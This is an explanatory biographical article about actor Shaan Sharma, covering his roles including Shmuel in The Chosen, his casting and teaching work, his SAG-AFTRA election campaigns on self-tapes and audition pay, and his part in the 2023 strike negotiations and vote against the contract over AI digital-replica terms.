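# Shaan Sharma: actor, SAG-AFTRA National Board member and 2023 negotiator

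## Acting, casting and teaching work

Shaan Sharma is an American actor, acting teacher and elected board member of SAG-AFTRA, the US union of about 160,000 actors, broadcasters and other performers. Television viewers know him best as Shmuel, a Pharisee in the biblical drama *The Chosen*. He also comes up in the debate over artificial intelligence in film because of his role in the 2023 negotiations over the union's main contract with the studios. He sat on the negotiating committee through a strike of nearly four months, then voted against the agreement that ended it, mainly because of its terms on consent to digital copies of actors.

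### How the union makes a contract

The Screen Actors Guild and the American Federation of Television and Radio Artists merged in March 2012 to form SAG-AFTRA. The union's branches are called locals. Members of the largest, in Los Angeles, elect the Los Angeles Local Board to run it, while the National Board governs the whole union. Candidates for these boards often campaign together as a slate. Sharma won a National Board seat in 2023, during the strike.

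The union's main agreement is the TV/Theatrical contract, which covers scripted television, film and streaming. The union negotiates it with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming companies. A negotiating committee of union members, working with the union's staff, bargains the terms and recommends a tentative contract to the National Board. If the board approves it, the members vote on whether to ratify it, and the contract has no force unless they do. In 2023 the negotiators reached a tentative agreement on November 8, and the members ratified it on December 5. Sharma belonged to both the committee and the board that autumn, which gave him a say at every stage.

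A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a performer's voice or likeness that a producer can use in place of the performer. A studio might scan an actor's face and body on set and later use software to place the copy in a scene the actor never played. A replica can also be made from existing footage or recordings, without the actor being present. Arguments about consent therefore concern when a producer has to ask, how precisely the producer has to describe the intended use, and how free an actor who needs the job is to refuse.

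### From Minnesota to Los Angeles

Sharma spent about ten years as a singer-songwriter in Minneapolis-St. Paul, where he also acted "as a support to my music", according to a video interview quoted in McCarty's *Why This CHOSEN Star Calls His Role ‘A Real Blessing’*. After he moved to Los Angeles, acting became his main pursuit and music came second. An undated interview in the actors' trade publication Backstage, *4 Things You Need to Know About Commercial Casting from Shaan Sharma*, puts the move in 2007.

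Sharma's earliest dated television role in *Shaan Sharma*, his page on the episode database TVmaze, is the manager of an Old Navy shop in the sitcom *1600 Penn* in March 2013, six years after his move. He appeared in ten more series before *The Chosen*.

| Year | Series | Role | Billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | *1600 Penn* | Old Navy manager | Co-star |
| 2014 | *Gortimer Gibbon's Life on Normal Street* (two episodes) | Egerton "The Egg" Murphy | Co-star |
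| 2015 | *Young & Hungry* | Photographer | Co-star |
| 2015 | *The Mindy Project* | Investment banker | Co-star |
| 2015 | *Rosewood* | Diego | Co-star |
| 2015 | *Life in Pieces* | Abraham | Guest star |
| 2016 | *Grey's Anatomy* (two episodes) | Omar Singh | Co-star |
| 2017 | *NCIS* | Rani Alfarah, a Jordanian intelligence officer | Guest star |
| 2017 | *A Kid Called Mayonnaise* (pilot) | Mr. Cavendish | Co-star |
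| 2017 | *SEAL Team* | Dr. Vincent Barbour | Guest star |
| 2018 | *Mr. Mercedes* (three episodes) | Dr. Sanjay Seth | Co-star |

Eight of the eleven credits are for co-star roles, the lower of the two billings, which usually means a small part, often a single scene. TVmaze's list is incomplete, since it omits his work on *Scandal* and the TBS comedy *Ground Floor*, which Backstage mentions. Even so, the credits suggest that Sharma spent his first decade in Los Angeles auditioning often and working a day or two at a time.

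### Shmuel in *The Chosen*

*The Chosen* is a drama about the life of Jesus and the people around him, created and directed by Dallas Jenkins. Plugged In's *The Chosen* reports that Jenkins told viewers that about 19,000 investors had crowdfunded the first season. For several years the series had no conventional broadcaster and reached its audience through its own app, YouTube and Facebook, and later cinemas. The first four episodes came out in April 2019.

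TVmaze lists Sharma among the starring cast for all 40 episodes of the first five seasons. This probably reflects his place in the main cast, since Shmuel is not constantly on screen.

The Pharisees were a movement within first-century Judaism known for strict attention to religious law, and in the Gospels they mostly appear as an unnamed group of opponents. The Bible Artist's *Yussif, Jairus, & Shmuel in The Chosen (Adapting Biblical Characters)* (2023) explains that the show's writers merged nameless Pharisees from several Gospel stories into Shmuel so that Jesus faces the same opponent each time and the audience can learn Shmuel's motives.

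In the first season, Shmuel is a former student of Nicodemus, a senior Pharisee who is drawn to Jesus. According to The Bible Artist's guide to the sixth episode, Shmuel is at the forefront of the first direct confrontation between Jesus and the Pharisees. In *Shaan Sharma on THE CHOSEN Season 4*, Sharma told the Christian review outlet Movieguide that Shmuel begins as a sceptic, becomes convinced that Jesus is a false prophet and then tries to have him held to account. At the end of season 3, Shmuel meets Jesus face to face, and the two go up a hill to pray.

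That meeting unsettles him. In season 4, according to Keating's episode summary, a passing remark about the death of John the Baptist deepens his doubts. His colleague Yanni, the better politician, then suggests that Shmuel should be the one to bring Jesus before the Sanhedrin, the high council in Jerusalem, and Shmuel concludes that he must.

In Season 5, Sharma's character becomes a real danger. He is one of four religious leaders who confront Jesus in the Temple, a scene pictured at the top of an episode guide in *The Chosen* (Chattaway, 2026). In the same episode, he insists on a detailed record of Jesus' words about destroying the Temple, which will be used as a charge at the trial. He later proposes executing Lazarus for blasphemy, which even an ally finds too extreme, and then brings Judas to the high priest Caiaphas, who needs an informer.

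The Bible Artist found Shmuel believable but a little cartoonish in the early seasons. The site complained that he was hard to take seriously as a threat because he lost every confrontation, and that he was never right about a false teacher. The fifth season addressed the first complaint. The site later concluded that Shmuel's zeal is sincere and that his certainty has made him a tool of what he thinks he is fighting.

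Sharma's own reading is similar. In the interview that McCarty quotes, he said that everyone can be so sure of being right that they miss a truth in plain view, and he called Shmuel "kind of a cautionary tale" about it. He thought people need good reason to drop what they were brought up to believe, but must also be able to recognise something "new and true".

Amazon took streaming rights to the series in a 2025 deal. The sixth season, about the last day of Jesus' life, opened on Prime Video on November 15, 2026 with three of its six episodes. The rest followed weekly, with the last due on December 6. The season will end with a film of the crucifixion, due in cinemas on March 12, 2027, and a seventh and final season will cover the resurrection. These dates come from the October press release *Prime Video Unveils the Official Trailer for THE CHOSEN Season Six* (2026). Sharma is not among the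 dozen returning actors listed there, though McCarty reports that he worked on the season.

### Casting sessions

For much of this time Sharma earned money as a session director, running auditions for commercials. An advertiser or its agency hires a casting director to find actors, and the casting director often sees dozens of people for one part. Sharma told Backstage that the session director's job has two parts, paid for separately. The casting studio pays the session director to operate the camera and software, record the auditions and build the web page that displays them. The casting director pays the same person to direct the actors, telling them what to do and giving notes until the performance is usable.

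The final choice is made not by the session director but by people who may know the actor only from the recording. In commercials, these are advertising agencies, commercial directors and finally the client. In "theatrical" casting, which in the trade means film and television drama as well as the stage, casters answer to writers and directors. Sharma thought this difference changed what an actor should do in an audition. Theatrical casters want to see the actor's own interpretation, and any note they give may only be to find out whether the actor can take direction. Commercial auditions involve far more instruction.

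Commercial casting also puts more weight on appearance. A commercial may last 30 seconds, which leaves no time to explain who the characters are, so viewers have to recognise a suburban mother or a sports fan at a glance. Appearance only narrows the choice, however. Sharma said that among actors who all look like sports fans, the choice depends on personality.

The work showed him up close how much labour goes into recording an audition and who pays for it, which most actors see only as performers. A self-tape is an audition that an actor records, usually at home, and sends to the casting office. Self-tapes are now common, and they move that labour to the actor, who has to find the camera, the light and someone to read the other lines, and who gets no notes in the room. Under a long-standing clause of the TV/Theatrical contract, an actor who auditions and is not hired can claim half a day's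 wage, known as audition pay. Self-tapes and audition pay both became central to Sharma's union campaigns.

How much casting work Sharma did is harder to establish, because the totals rest on his own word. According to his IMDb biography, which reads as self-supplied, he spent "more than a decade" running sessions for over 45 of the top commercial casting directors in Los Angeles. Another biography, on the actors' site Secret Actor Society, gives ten years and more than 400 projects. That would be about 40 projects a year, a believable load for a freelancer, though "casting" a project must here mean running its sessions. A Backstage interview supports part of this account. It credits him with seven years of sessions at the time, which dates the interview to about 2014 or later, and names two of the casting directors, Joe Blake and Cathi Carlton.

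### Teaching and writing

Sharma's teaching grew out of his casting work. By the time of his Backstage interview, he had taught a commercial workshop at Act Now! in Sherman Oaks, Los Angeles, for three years. He had also added an on-camera acting class because students wanted to continue. He later founded The Storytellers Conservatory, an on-camera acting studio in Los Angeles. GetPodcast's *The Storytellers Conservatory* describes the studio's podcast of the same name as a mix of interviews, lessons and union news.

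He also put the casting-room advice into a book, *A Session Director's Guide to Commercial Acting in L.A.* Later biographies give the title as *Commercial Acting in L.A.: A Session Director's Guide* and mention an audiobook. Sharma called the fourth chapter, whose title begins "Learn how to ACT, dummy", the most important. In it he argues that actors fail because they have too little training and do not practise regularly. He told Backstage that Los Angeles is the Super Bowl of acting and that a professional football player would train every day. He had little patience for actors who look down on commercials, since the money pays for classes and lets many people act full time.

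The biographies credit Sharma with more than 50 advice articles for performers. His Backstage author page links to his articles, which confirms that he wrote for it but not the number. His university work is less well documented. A biography that SAG-AFTRA posted for a January 2024 workshop lists him as a guest lecturer at the University of Southern California (USC), UCLA and Chapman University, and as an adjunct (part-time) professor at Pace University's School of Performing Arts. A guest lecturer may only visit a colleague's class, and Secret Actor Society names Kevin McCorkle as the colleague at USC.

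With the producers Mark Knell and Jack Levy, Sharma also created Table Read, a podcast in which established actors, including Mark Hamill and Rosario Dawson, perform unproduced scripts. In remarks that McCarty quotes, Sharma said the idea was to give good stories sitting on writers' hard drives a second chance to sell. If the audience grew, some scripts might already have a following when a studio received them.

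Sharma did some of his teaching within SAG-AFTRA, which runs a conservatory of classes and workshops for its members. By November 2018 the union was advertising him as a member of its Conservatory Committee and the teacher of a three-hour workshop on commercial and on-camera careers. In February 2019 he taught a similar session, named after his book, at the union's Los Angeles headquarters, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Commercial Acting in LA*. The undated biography on Secret Actor Society lists him as chair of the Los Angeles conservatory's curriculum and faculty subcommittees. By then he also sat on the Los Angeles Local Board and served as a replacement on the National Board, filling in for absent members.

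## Union elections and the campaign over auditions, 2021 to 2023

By August 2017, Sharma was running for SAG-AFTRA's Los Angeles Local Board, its National Board and a delegate seat at its convention, where delegates vote on resolutions. He missed the Local Board by six votes, receiving 3,090 to Catherine Dent's 3,096 for the last of the 41 seats (SAG-AFTRA, 2017). He also lost the National Board race but became a convention delegate. He won his first Local Board seat in 2019 (SAG-AFTRA, 2019), so he entered the 2021 election as a sitting board member.

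| Election | Ballots returned | Local Board (41 seats) | National Board | Convention delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11,831 | 3,090 votes, 42nd, lost | 2,759 votes, 26th for 15 seats, lost | 2,450 votes, won |
| 2019 | 12,743 | 4,291 votes, 14th, won | Did not run | 3,523 votes, won |
| 2021 | 13,728 | 4,769 votes, 18th, won | 3,833 votes, 19th for 14 seats, lost | 3,566 votes, won |
| 2023 | 10,697 | 4,497 votes, 11th, won | 3,830 votes, 12th for 13 seats, won | Did not run |

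Under the rules in an election notice from SAG-AFTRA (2019), Local Board members and convention delegates can sit in for National Board members from Los Angeles who cannot attend a meeting, so Sharma could serve on the National Board as a replacement before he won a seat there. In his 2023 campaign, he cited six years of "Local and National Board service", but he had held an elected board seat for four. The total reaches six only if he counted from 2017, when his delegate's seat would have let him fill in for others.

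Besides teaching at the union's Conservatory, Sharma used his Backstage columns to recruit volunteers. In *How to Take Full Advantage of Your SAG-AFTRA Membership*, he urged members who had never visited the union's offices to go and offer their help, and gave his email address so that he could find them something to do. In *Stand Up for Your Union*, he criticised union actors who secretly take non-union jobs and objected to "financial core" status, under which people give up full membership, pay reduced fees and can work non-union. He argued that the union suffers from "a thousand small cuts", even though one actor doing this may seem harmless.

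He also belonged to Solidarity, which his page of links describes as a "grassroots, nonpartisan" education group for SAG-AFTRA members. The page also includes "Tragedy & Hope", a letter he wrote to the membership in 2021. Sharma ran for office that year with one of the union's two main parties.

### The 2021 election

MembershipFirst, a party within the union, was in opposition nationally but had long dominated Los Angeles. Its main rival was Unite for Strength. In August 2021 Modine and Fisher (2021), the MembershipFirst candidates for national president and secretary-treasurer, sent members a voter guide that listed Sharma as a candidate for the Local Board, the National Board and a delegate's seat.

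Modine and Fisher's covering letter was mainly about the union's health plan, which had recently dropped almost 12,000 people. They blamed the national leadership for this. They also argued that weak bargaining had let actors' pay fall even as streaming created more work.

Sharma's statement for the Local Board race, printed in SAG-AFTRA's *Voter's Guide and Voting Instructions for the 2021 Los Angeles Local Election* (2021), discussed the cost and inconvenience of looking for work but did not mention the health plan. He said online casting services charged actors more than $600 a year for access to jobs. He wanted guidelines to protect members from unreasonable self-tape demands, more contact with casting directors, writers, directors and producers, and better training. He also described a "culture of fear, intimidation, and retaliation" that stopped members from speaking up in auditions,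 on set and inside the union.

MembershipFirst won all three of the local's officer posts, 31 of the 41 Local Board seats for actors and performers, and 11 of the 14 National Board seats, according to *Jodi Long Elected President of SAG-AFTRA's L.A. Local* (Jimmy Star's World). Sharma kept his Local Board seat but missed the National Board. The official count from SAG-AFTRA (2021) puts him last among the slate's fourteen National Board candidates, 569 votes behind David Jolliffe, who took the final seat.

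Fame was probably a factor. The National Board ballot listed 39 candidates, and MembershipFirst's most successful ones included Matthew Modine, Sharon Stone, Brad Garrett and Sean Astin. *The Chosen* was in its second season and had a far smaller audience than their best-known work.

### Work on the Local Board

In SAG-AFTRA's *Voter’s Guide and Voting Instructions for the 2023 Los Angeles Local Election* (2023), Sharma said he had led efforts to protect members from abusive self-tape practices, relaunched the Los Angeles Conservatory with its first vetting process for instructors, restarted table reads with members of the Writers Guild of America, and rebuilt the orientation sessions for members "from the ground up". The union prints candidates' statements as it receives them and does not endorse their contents, so the guide is evidence only of what he claimed.

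Other candidates in the same guide also took credit for work on self-tapes. Jodi Long, the local's president, chaired the national task force on the subject. Michelle Bonilla had written two self-tape resolutions that the 2021 convention passed, and Sarah Ramos had served on both the local and national self-tape committees. This work was one of Sharma's 2021 promises, and he may well have led part of it, but he was one of several people pushing for it.

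His role at the Conservatory is better supported. The author's note to *Theo & Juliet*, his article for the casting site Casting Frontier, names him as the Conservatory's co-chair, though he probably supplied the note himself. The Conservatory may also have needed a relaunch. In the 2021 guide, Sean Astin complained that the national leadership had cancelled all of the local's committee meetings for well over a year during the pandemic. Those cancellations would also explain why the table reads had to resume. The claim that nobody had vetted instructors before rests on Sharma's word.

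The claim about orientations has partial support, since Christian Telesmar, another candidate, mentioned serving on an orientation subcommittee. Sharma therefore probably did not work alone, and it is unclear how much of the redesign was his. In 2023 he did not mention the casting-site fees that had opened his 2021 statement.

### The audition pay clause

Guidelines on self-tapes could limit what casting offices ask for, but the actor's work would still be unpaid. Jacobin's *Actors Want to Be Paid for Auditions* (2023) puts that work at an hour or more per tape. Its example is the actor Thomas Ochoa, whose agent advised him never to turn down an audition and to fit holidays and family visits into the industry's slow periods.

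The union's contract already promised payment, through a 1937 clause on screen tests and a 1947 guarantee covering auditions. According to Jacobin, few members knew about the guarantee until 2019, when the actor Charlie Bodin came across the language in an old Screen Actors Guild contract in a library. Bodin then built a large spreadsheet comparing the union's agreements over the decades. He also ran for convention delegate that year and lost, with 895 votes to Sharma's 3,523.

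In September 2022 the union published a statement in which it acknowledged "a lack of clarity" about the requirement, set out when a member could claim, and confirmed that the clause was still in force. A group of members, with Ochoa among the founders, campaigned under the name Auditions Are Work to have the clause enforced. The studios had already agreed to it, at least on paper, so the group was not seeking a new benefit.

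Sharma argued for audition pay in Democracy Now!'s *We Demand Respect*, an interview broadcast the day after the union called its 2023 strike. The interviewer said that the contract had required audition pay for more than 86 years but that the requirement had never taken effect. Sharma disagreed. He said that in the union's early days almost all performers were under contract to a studio such as MGM or Paramount, which paid them every week and gave them acting and dancing lessons, so their auditions were part of a paid job.

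That system began to break up after Olivia de Havilland won her lawsuit against Warner Bros. in a California appeals court in 1944. Actors increasingly worked from one film to the next, with no salary in between. Sharma believed the contract entitled these independent performers to payment for the creative work they put into auditions. The 1947 guarantee came three years after the ruling, which is consistent with his view but does not show what the negotiators intended.

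Sharma's second argument was that actors contribute intellectual property to a production when they audition. An actor's interpretation can help the writers see the material in a new way, and they sometimes rewrite the part or the script as a result. He added that self-tapes had also left actors to do the technical work of casting, and their friends and relatives to work unpaid as readers.

The creative argument is stronger for some auditions than others. An actor who reads several scenes for a leading role may well change how the writers think about it, but this is much less likely when the part is a shop manager with two lines. The argument about technical labour applies to both.

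Sharma blamed poor "contract literacy" for members' failure to claim the money. He said they did not read their contracts and the union had not taught them properly. Solidarity and much of his other union work tried to address this problem. His own complaint about retaliation suggests another reason, since an actor who bills a producer may need the same casting director to call again the following week.

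### Could it be worth a billion dollars?

Sharma told Democracy Now! that audition pay could put "almost a billion dollars" into the hands of working-class members. To show the need, he said that only 12.5% of members qualified for the union's health insurance, which required earnings of $26,470, and concluded that 87% did not earn more than $26,000 a year. But the threshold applies only to earnings under union contracts, and many members have other jobs, so the figure is a better measure of how little union work there is than of members' total income.

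He did not explain how he arrived at a billion dollars or say what period it covered. If he meant a year, it would pay for about 1.85 million auditions at half a day's union minimum, which was about $541 in 2023. That is between 11 and 12 auditions a year for each of the union's 160,000 members.

Many members, such as broadcasters, rarely or never audition for film and television, so the average for working actors would have to be higher. The number is still possible, since 20,000 actors each sending in two tapes a week would produce about 2.1 million a year. But the calculation assumes that every tape would qualify for payment, and some might not meet the conditions in the union's 2022 statement.

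The bigger problem with the billion-dollar estimate is that producers would request far fewer tapes if they had to pay for them. A casting office that invited 200 actors to tape for a one-day part and hired none of them would owe them $108,200, about a hundred times the minimum wage for the part itself. The billion dollars is therefore best understood as the approximate value of the unpaid work at the contract rate, and actual payments would probably be much lower.

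Fewer auditions would hurt some actors more than others. Casting directors with room for only ten people would probably choose those they already knew, and a newcomer might lose the chance to be seen. Self-tapes, for all their faults, make it easy to consider someone unknown. This is a serious objection for a union in which most members are struggling to find work.

Supporters can reasonably reply that most of the 200 actors in the example had almost no chance of getting the part, yet each gave up at least an hour to try. If auditions were paid, fewer actors would audition, but those who did would have better odds and would be paid even if they didn't get the part. Whether actors would be better off overall depends on how many of the lost auditions would have led to jobs, and neither Sharma nor Jacobin gives figures on that.

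Another common-sense objection is that people who apply for other jobs do not usually expect payment for the interview. Sharma would answer that an audition is a sample of the work itself, done to the employer's instructions. A simpler answer is that the studios agreed to pay when they accepted the clause. But hardly anyone held them to it for decades, so producers could argue that both sides had long accepted free auditions as normal. Individual claims would do little to change that unless the union backed them.

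### The 2023 election

By the summer of 2023 the union's parties had put their rivalry aside for the contract talks. Fran Drescher, who had beaten Modine for the presidency in 2021, led a joint slate with Joely Fisher, his running mate. Sharma was on it, as were Jason George, Katie Von Till and Woody Schultz, all Unite for Strength candidates in 2021. Jodi Long told voters in the 2023 guide that the purpose was to have "the most power at the negotiating table".

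The alliance changed whom Sharma's side blamed for the union's problems. In 2021 Modine and Fisher had attacked the national leaders over the health plan. In his Democracy Now! interview, Sharma blamed the employers, who paid into the plan only on earnings up to a ceiling that they had failed to raise. He gave the example of Ed Asner, a former Screen Actors Guild president who lost his coverage at 91. Asner had given up residuals, the payments for reuse of an actor's work, to help establish the plan in 1960.

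Most of the opposition now came from independents. They wanted open board meetings and an outside audit of the union's finances or benefit plans. One of them, Brent Sexton, called the joint slate's members "deceivers".

In the September 8, 2023 count, Sharma won re-election to the Local Board and took the last of the twelve four-year National Board seats (SAG-AFTRA, 2023). He finished 49 votes ahead of Elliott Gould, an independent who placed thirteenth and won a two-year term. Sarah Ramos, who had campaigned on the value of actors' work in auditions, came next and did not win a National Board seat, but she and Ochoa both won Local Board seats.

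Sharma won a seat on the National Board with 3,830 votes, three fewer than when he lost in 2021. Members returned 3,031 fewer ballots, a fall of 22%, so almost the same number of votes raised his share from 27.9% to 35.8%. Lower turnout alone would not have been enough, because his 2021 share of the smaller vote would have given him about 2,990 votes, too few to win.

He also had easier competition. Twelve of the fourteen people who won National Board seats in 2021, including Modine, Stone, Garrett and Astin, were not on the 2023 ballot, mostly because they were halfway through four-year terms. The joint slate also helped, because supporters of both old parties were now asked to vote for him. In 2021, members who voted the Unite for Strength ticket had no reason to choose him.

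## The 2023 negotiating committee and the strike

Sharma won his National Board seat on September 8, 2023, the 57th day of the strike. He had already served on the union's TV/Theatrical Negotiating Committee for at least three months. He joined it when his only board seat was on the Los Angeles Local Board.

### The committee and Sharma's place on it

In its winter magazine, SAG-AFTRA (2023) described the committee as dozens of members with different backgrounds and kinds of work. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director and chief negotiator, led the talks with the AMPTP. Fran Drescher, the union's president, was responsible for keeping the committee together and often let people speak well past their allotted time. Jodi Long, president of the Los Angeles Local, described herself in the 2023 voter guide as the committee's co-chair. Sean Astin, Sarah Ramos and Lisa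 Ann Walter also served on the committee.

Sharma may have been an alternate on the negotiating committee rather than a full member. Democracy Now! introduced him as a member. He told voters in August 2023 that he had "served on" the committee "for the first time", which fits either position. Movieguide's *Why SAG-AFTRA Deal Did Not Receive Full Approval from National Board* calls him "an alternate negotiating team member". This more specific description is probably right, since people often use "member" loosely for anyone who sits on a committee. But Movieguide could have confused two roles, because Local Board members serve as alternates on the National Board.

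Whether Sharma was a full member of the committee or an alternate matters because the committee approved the final deal unanimously on November 8. He told the Los Angeles Times that he voted against it on the National Board two days later (*SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections*, 2023). It is unclear whether alternates could vote. If he was an alternate and they could not, the unanimous result did not include him. If he did have a vote, he either missed the meeting, abstained or changed his position within two days.

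### Five weeks of talks

The studios negotiated with the writers first, then the directors, then the actors. The writers went on strike on May 2. The directors reached a tentative agreement late on June 3, and in a letter the next day SAG-AFTRA (2023) congratulated them but declined to judge terms it had not yet seen in detail. The actors' talks opened on June 7, a little over three weeks before their contract was due to expire on June 30.

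Before the talks began, the union had asked its members to authorize a strike. Volunteers made nearly 34,000 phone calls, and on June 5 the union announced that 97.9% of about 65,000 voters had voted yes. This let the leadership call a strike without a second vote. Matt Bush, who ran for the Local Board that summer, told voters that he and other members had forced the issue because they sensed "timidness" in the union's leadership.

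On June 30 the two sides extended the contract by twelve days, to the end of July 12. TV Technology's *SAG-AFTRA, Studios Extend Contract Talks to July 12* (2023) reports that they also agreed to keep a media blackout and not comment publicly on the negotiations. As the new deadline approached, the AMPTP asked for a federal mediator. SAG-AFTRA called the request a "cynical ploy" to gain another extension, and the mediator's last-minute effort failed.

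The contract expired without a deal. According to SAG-AFTRA (2023), the committee voted unanimously to recommend a strike. The National Board called one on July 13, also unanimously, and it took effect just after midnight.

### The Democracy Now! interview

Sharma gave his fullest early account of the dispute to Democracy Now! on July 14, the first day of the strike. He spoke from Salt Lake City, where he was filming the fourth season of *The Chosen*.

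Sharma said the union had arrived with a fair package and the studios had stalled. In his account, they wasted the twelve-day extension and cancelled meetings, and probably wanted the extra time only to promote their summer films. This is somewhat plausible given the timing, since striking actors stop publicising studio films. But avoiding a second strike was also an obvious reason for the studios to keep talking. The AMPTP accused the union of walking away from an offer that included historic increases in pay and residuals. Because of the blackout, most of what outsiders know about those weeks comes from one side or the other.

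Sharma also accused the companies of trying to "impoverish us" until the union took a bad deal. Three days earlier, the trade publication Deadline had quoted an unnamed studio executive who described almost the same plan for the striking writers, which was to wait until they began losing their homes. The quotation shows that someone at a studio talked this way, but it is weak evidence that the companies had a joint policy and even weaker evidence that they had one aimed at actors.

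Sharma's other charges were harder to check because he gave no names or examples. He said the studios' representatives had threatened performers' careers, lied and leaked to the press, and insulted children over their rights on set and their health and pension contributions.

Sharma's economic argument was about how actors support themselves between jobs. On broadcast television, a popular programme earned advertising money and could later be sold to other channels as repeats. Actors received residuals as it did so, and a successful show could support them for years. Streaming services collect monthly subscriptions instead. Sharma said that actors got no share of that money and that their later income was no longer tied to a show's success.

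He was right about the connection, but streaming services did pay some residuals. In its summer magazine, SAG-AFTRA (2023) put the average 2022 residual payment under the TV/Theatrical contract at $225 and proposed a share of streaming revenue in addition to the existing system.

Democracy Now! played Sharma a clip of Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, calling the actors' expectations "just not realistic". Sharma replied that the companies had spent recklessly on programmes to attract subscribers and were now claiming to be short of money because Wall Street wanted profits. He did not think employees should pay for that gamble.

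Sharma blamed the cap on employers' contributions for the state of the union's health plan, for which only one in eight members qualified. Employers contributed only on the part of an actor's fee for each episode that fell below the cap, which the union said had not changed in 40 years. As fees rose with inflation, employers owed no contributions on a growing share of them. The contract that ended the strike raised the cap by about 43% for one-hour programmes and 67% for half-hour ones. The union expected the increase to bring in more than $180 million for its benefit plans over the life of the contract.

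Sharma said the studios had rewritten the union's proposals on artificial intelligence to give themselves the right to scan performers and own their likenesses forever, even after death. The studios could then use the copies in films without consent or payment, he said. He called this "inhumane" and said background performers, or extras, were especially vulnerable.

The AMPTP called its AI offer "groundbreaking" and said it protected actors' digital likenesses. This contradicts Sharma's account, but the summary included no terms showing how the protection worked. The day before, Crabtree-Ireland had said the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for one day, and use the scans in any project forever without further consent or pay. Sharma made the claim about performers in general, so the part about background actors is better supported. The committee sent members a chart of the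 two sides' positions on July 17, but this was also the union's account.

### How *The Chosen* kept filming

Sharma was in Utah that Friday, but the cast could not work. Dallas Jenkins, the series' creator, had announced on Thursday that production had to stop because the union would not grant an exemption in time. According to CBN's *'The Chosen' Granted Waiver to Continue Shooting Despite Actors Strike*, he planned to spend the next day on shots that needed no actors. He complained on Instagram that each day's delay cost the production hundreds of thousands of dollars. The union granted the exemption before the weekend ended, and the show told its followers that shooting would continue on Monday.

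The series called this a waiver, but SAG-AFTRA told members that its Interim Agreement "is not a waiver". The agreement required producers to accept the terms of the union's last offer, which the AMPTP had refused, whereas a waiver would have excused the producers from the strike. It was open only to independent productions that the union had vetted. The union wanted to keep some of its members in work while the big studios stood idle, and to show that its demands were affordable.

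*The Chosen* qualified for an interim agreement because of how it funded season 4. In a statement reported by Fox News, the producers called the season "entirely independent" and said donations covered all of it. The series had deals with larger distributors, but these applied only to the first three seasons, according to TV Insider's *Christian Drama ‘The Chosen’ Gets SAG Waiver to Continue Filming Amid Strike*. It was the first television series to secure an interim agreement, according to Religion News Service's *The Chosen resumes filming after strike threatened to stall season 4* (2023).

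A spokesperson told Religion News Service that whatever contract the union and the AMPTP eventually signed would also apply retroactively to the show. But the union later advised that pay actors had already earned under an interim agreement would stand, and that the new contract would apply only after ratification.

This was awkward for Sharma because the negotiating committee had approved the policy of interim agreements, and his employer was among the first to benefit. But the committee made that decision before the talks began, and Jenkins's public complaints about the delay make special treatment seem unlikely.

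### The break in talks and the November deal

The two sides did not bargain again until October 2, almost twelve weeks after the contract expired. The writers had settled in late September, and many actors hoped their own talks would go quickly. The AMPTP broke off the talks after nine days, on October 11, and agreed to return on October 24. The union learned this during its national convention and cut the meeting to a single day as a result.

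Movieguide reports that pay was settled fairly soon after the writers' deal and that AI was the only issue left in the final weeks. In early November the studios presented what they called their "last, best, and final offer". The union's negotiators rejected it because, according to Common Dreams' *A Nightmare Scenario*, they thought it gave highly paid actors too little protection from AI. The committee deliberated for more than ten hours on November 7. It approved a tentative agreement the next afternoon, the 118th day of the strike, which it suspended from just after midnight.

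Minimum pay rose by 7% immediately, by 4% in July 2024 and by 3.5% in July 2025. In the summer of 2023, the union had said that inflation had cut the real value of its minimum rates by 10% since 2020. Recovering that loss required a rise of about 11.1%, so the first two increases, which together came to 11.28%, roughly made up for it, not counting later inflation. The union valued the whole agreement at $1.014 billion in new pay and benefit contributions. The agreement included a bonus for actors in successful streaming shows, but not the general share of revenue that the union had first sought.

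The National Board approved the deal by 86% to 14%. Jacobin's *In SAG-AFTRA Ratification Vote, AI Is the Biggest Source of Contention* (2023) took the split as a sign that ratification would be harder than it had been for the writers, 99% of whom had voted for their contract.

### The new rules on self-tapes

The contract also dealt with the problem on which Sharma had campaigned since 2021. In its questions and answers for members, SAG-AFTRA (2023) listed these limits on what producers could ask for:

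- Producers had to send the script pages at least 48 hours before the deadline, or 72 hours for children, not counting weekends and holidays.
- A first tape could cover no more than eight pages, and a later one no more than twelve.
- Producers could not ask for nudity or for clothing more revealing than ordinary swimwear.
- They had to offer some actors a live audition, online or in person, on a first-come, first-served basis, with accommodations for older, disabled and child performers.

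Under the notice rule, an actor who received a script at 6 p.m. on a Friday would have until 6 p.m. on Tuesday. Producers could give less time when their casting schedule required it, for example if they had just added a role or needed a replacement. That exception is reasonable, but actors most need the protection when casting is last-minute. None of the rules the union highlighted limited the fees charged by online casting sites, which the union had criticised during the strike and Sharma had attacked in 2021.

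The wording most open to dispute concerned memorisation. Producers could not require actors to memorise their lines for a self-tape, and had to pay them if they required it anyway. They could require memorisation for live online auditions, but had to pay for it under the contract's existing terms.

Supporters of audition pay worried that this made payment seem to depend on memorisation. They believed the 1947 guarantee already covered auditions in general, but a producer could now answer that the actor had been free to read from the page and was owed nothing. Many actors would learn the lines anyway, unpaid, because a performer looking down at a script is at a disadvantage against one who is not.

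The wording also has a more favourable reading. It required payment for memorisation, which casting offices had been demanding for free, and its reference to existing terms suggests that the old guarantee remained in the contract. But an actor claiming payment under that guarantee for an ordinary self-tape would now have to explain why the new rule mentioned payment only for memorisation.

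## The vote against the 2023 contract and union work since

Sharma voted against the contract when the National Board met by video conference on November 10, 2023. The negotiating committee approved it unanimously, but Sharma may not have been part of that vote, since some committee members couldn't vote. The New Republic identifies Nicole Cyrille as one of the non-voting members.

According to the Associated Press' *Hollywood actors union board approves strike-ending deal as leaders tout money gains* (2023), the board uses weighted votes, so the 86% to 14% result does not show how many people were opposed, and union leaders would not identify them. RightsTech's *SAG-AFTRA Board Members Explain ‘No’ Votes* puts the opposition at eight or more of the board's 80 members. TheWrap counted nine out of 75, including Matthew Modine.

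The deal was always very likely to pass. Many board members had helped negotiate it, and some actors had already gone back to work. Rejecting it would have meant reopening talks and perhaps resuming a strike that the union's leaders had just declared over.

### Sharma's objection and Johnson's

Sharma and another board member, Anne-Marie Johnson, explained their votes publicly. Both had several reservations but said AI was the main one. Johnson opposed any use of it. She thought only humans should appear in work made for the public, and that the contract's other gains were worthless without that.

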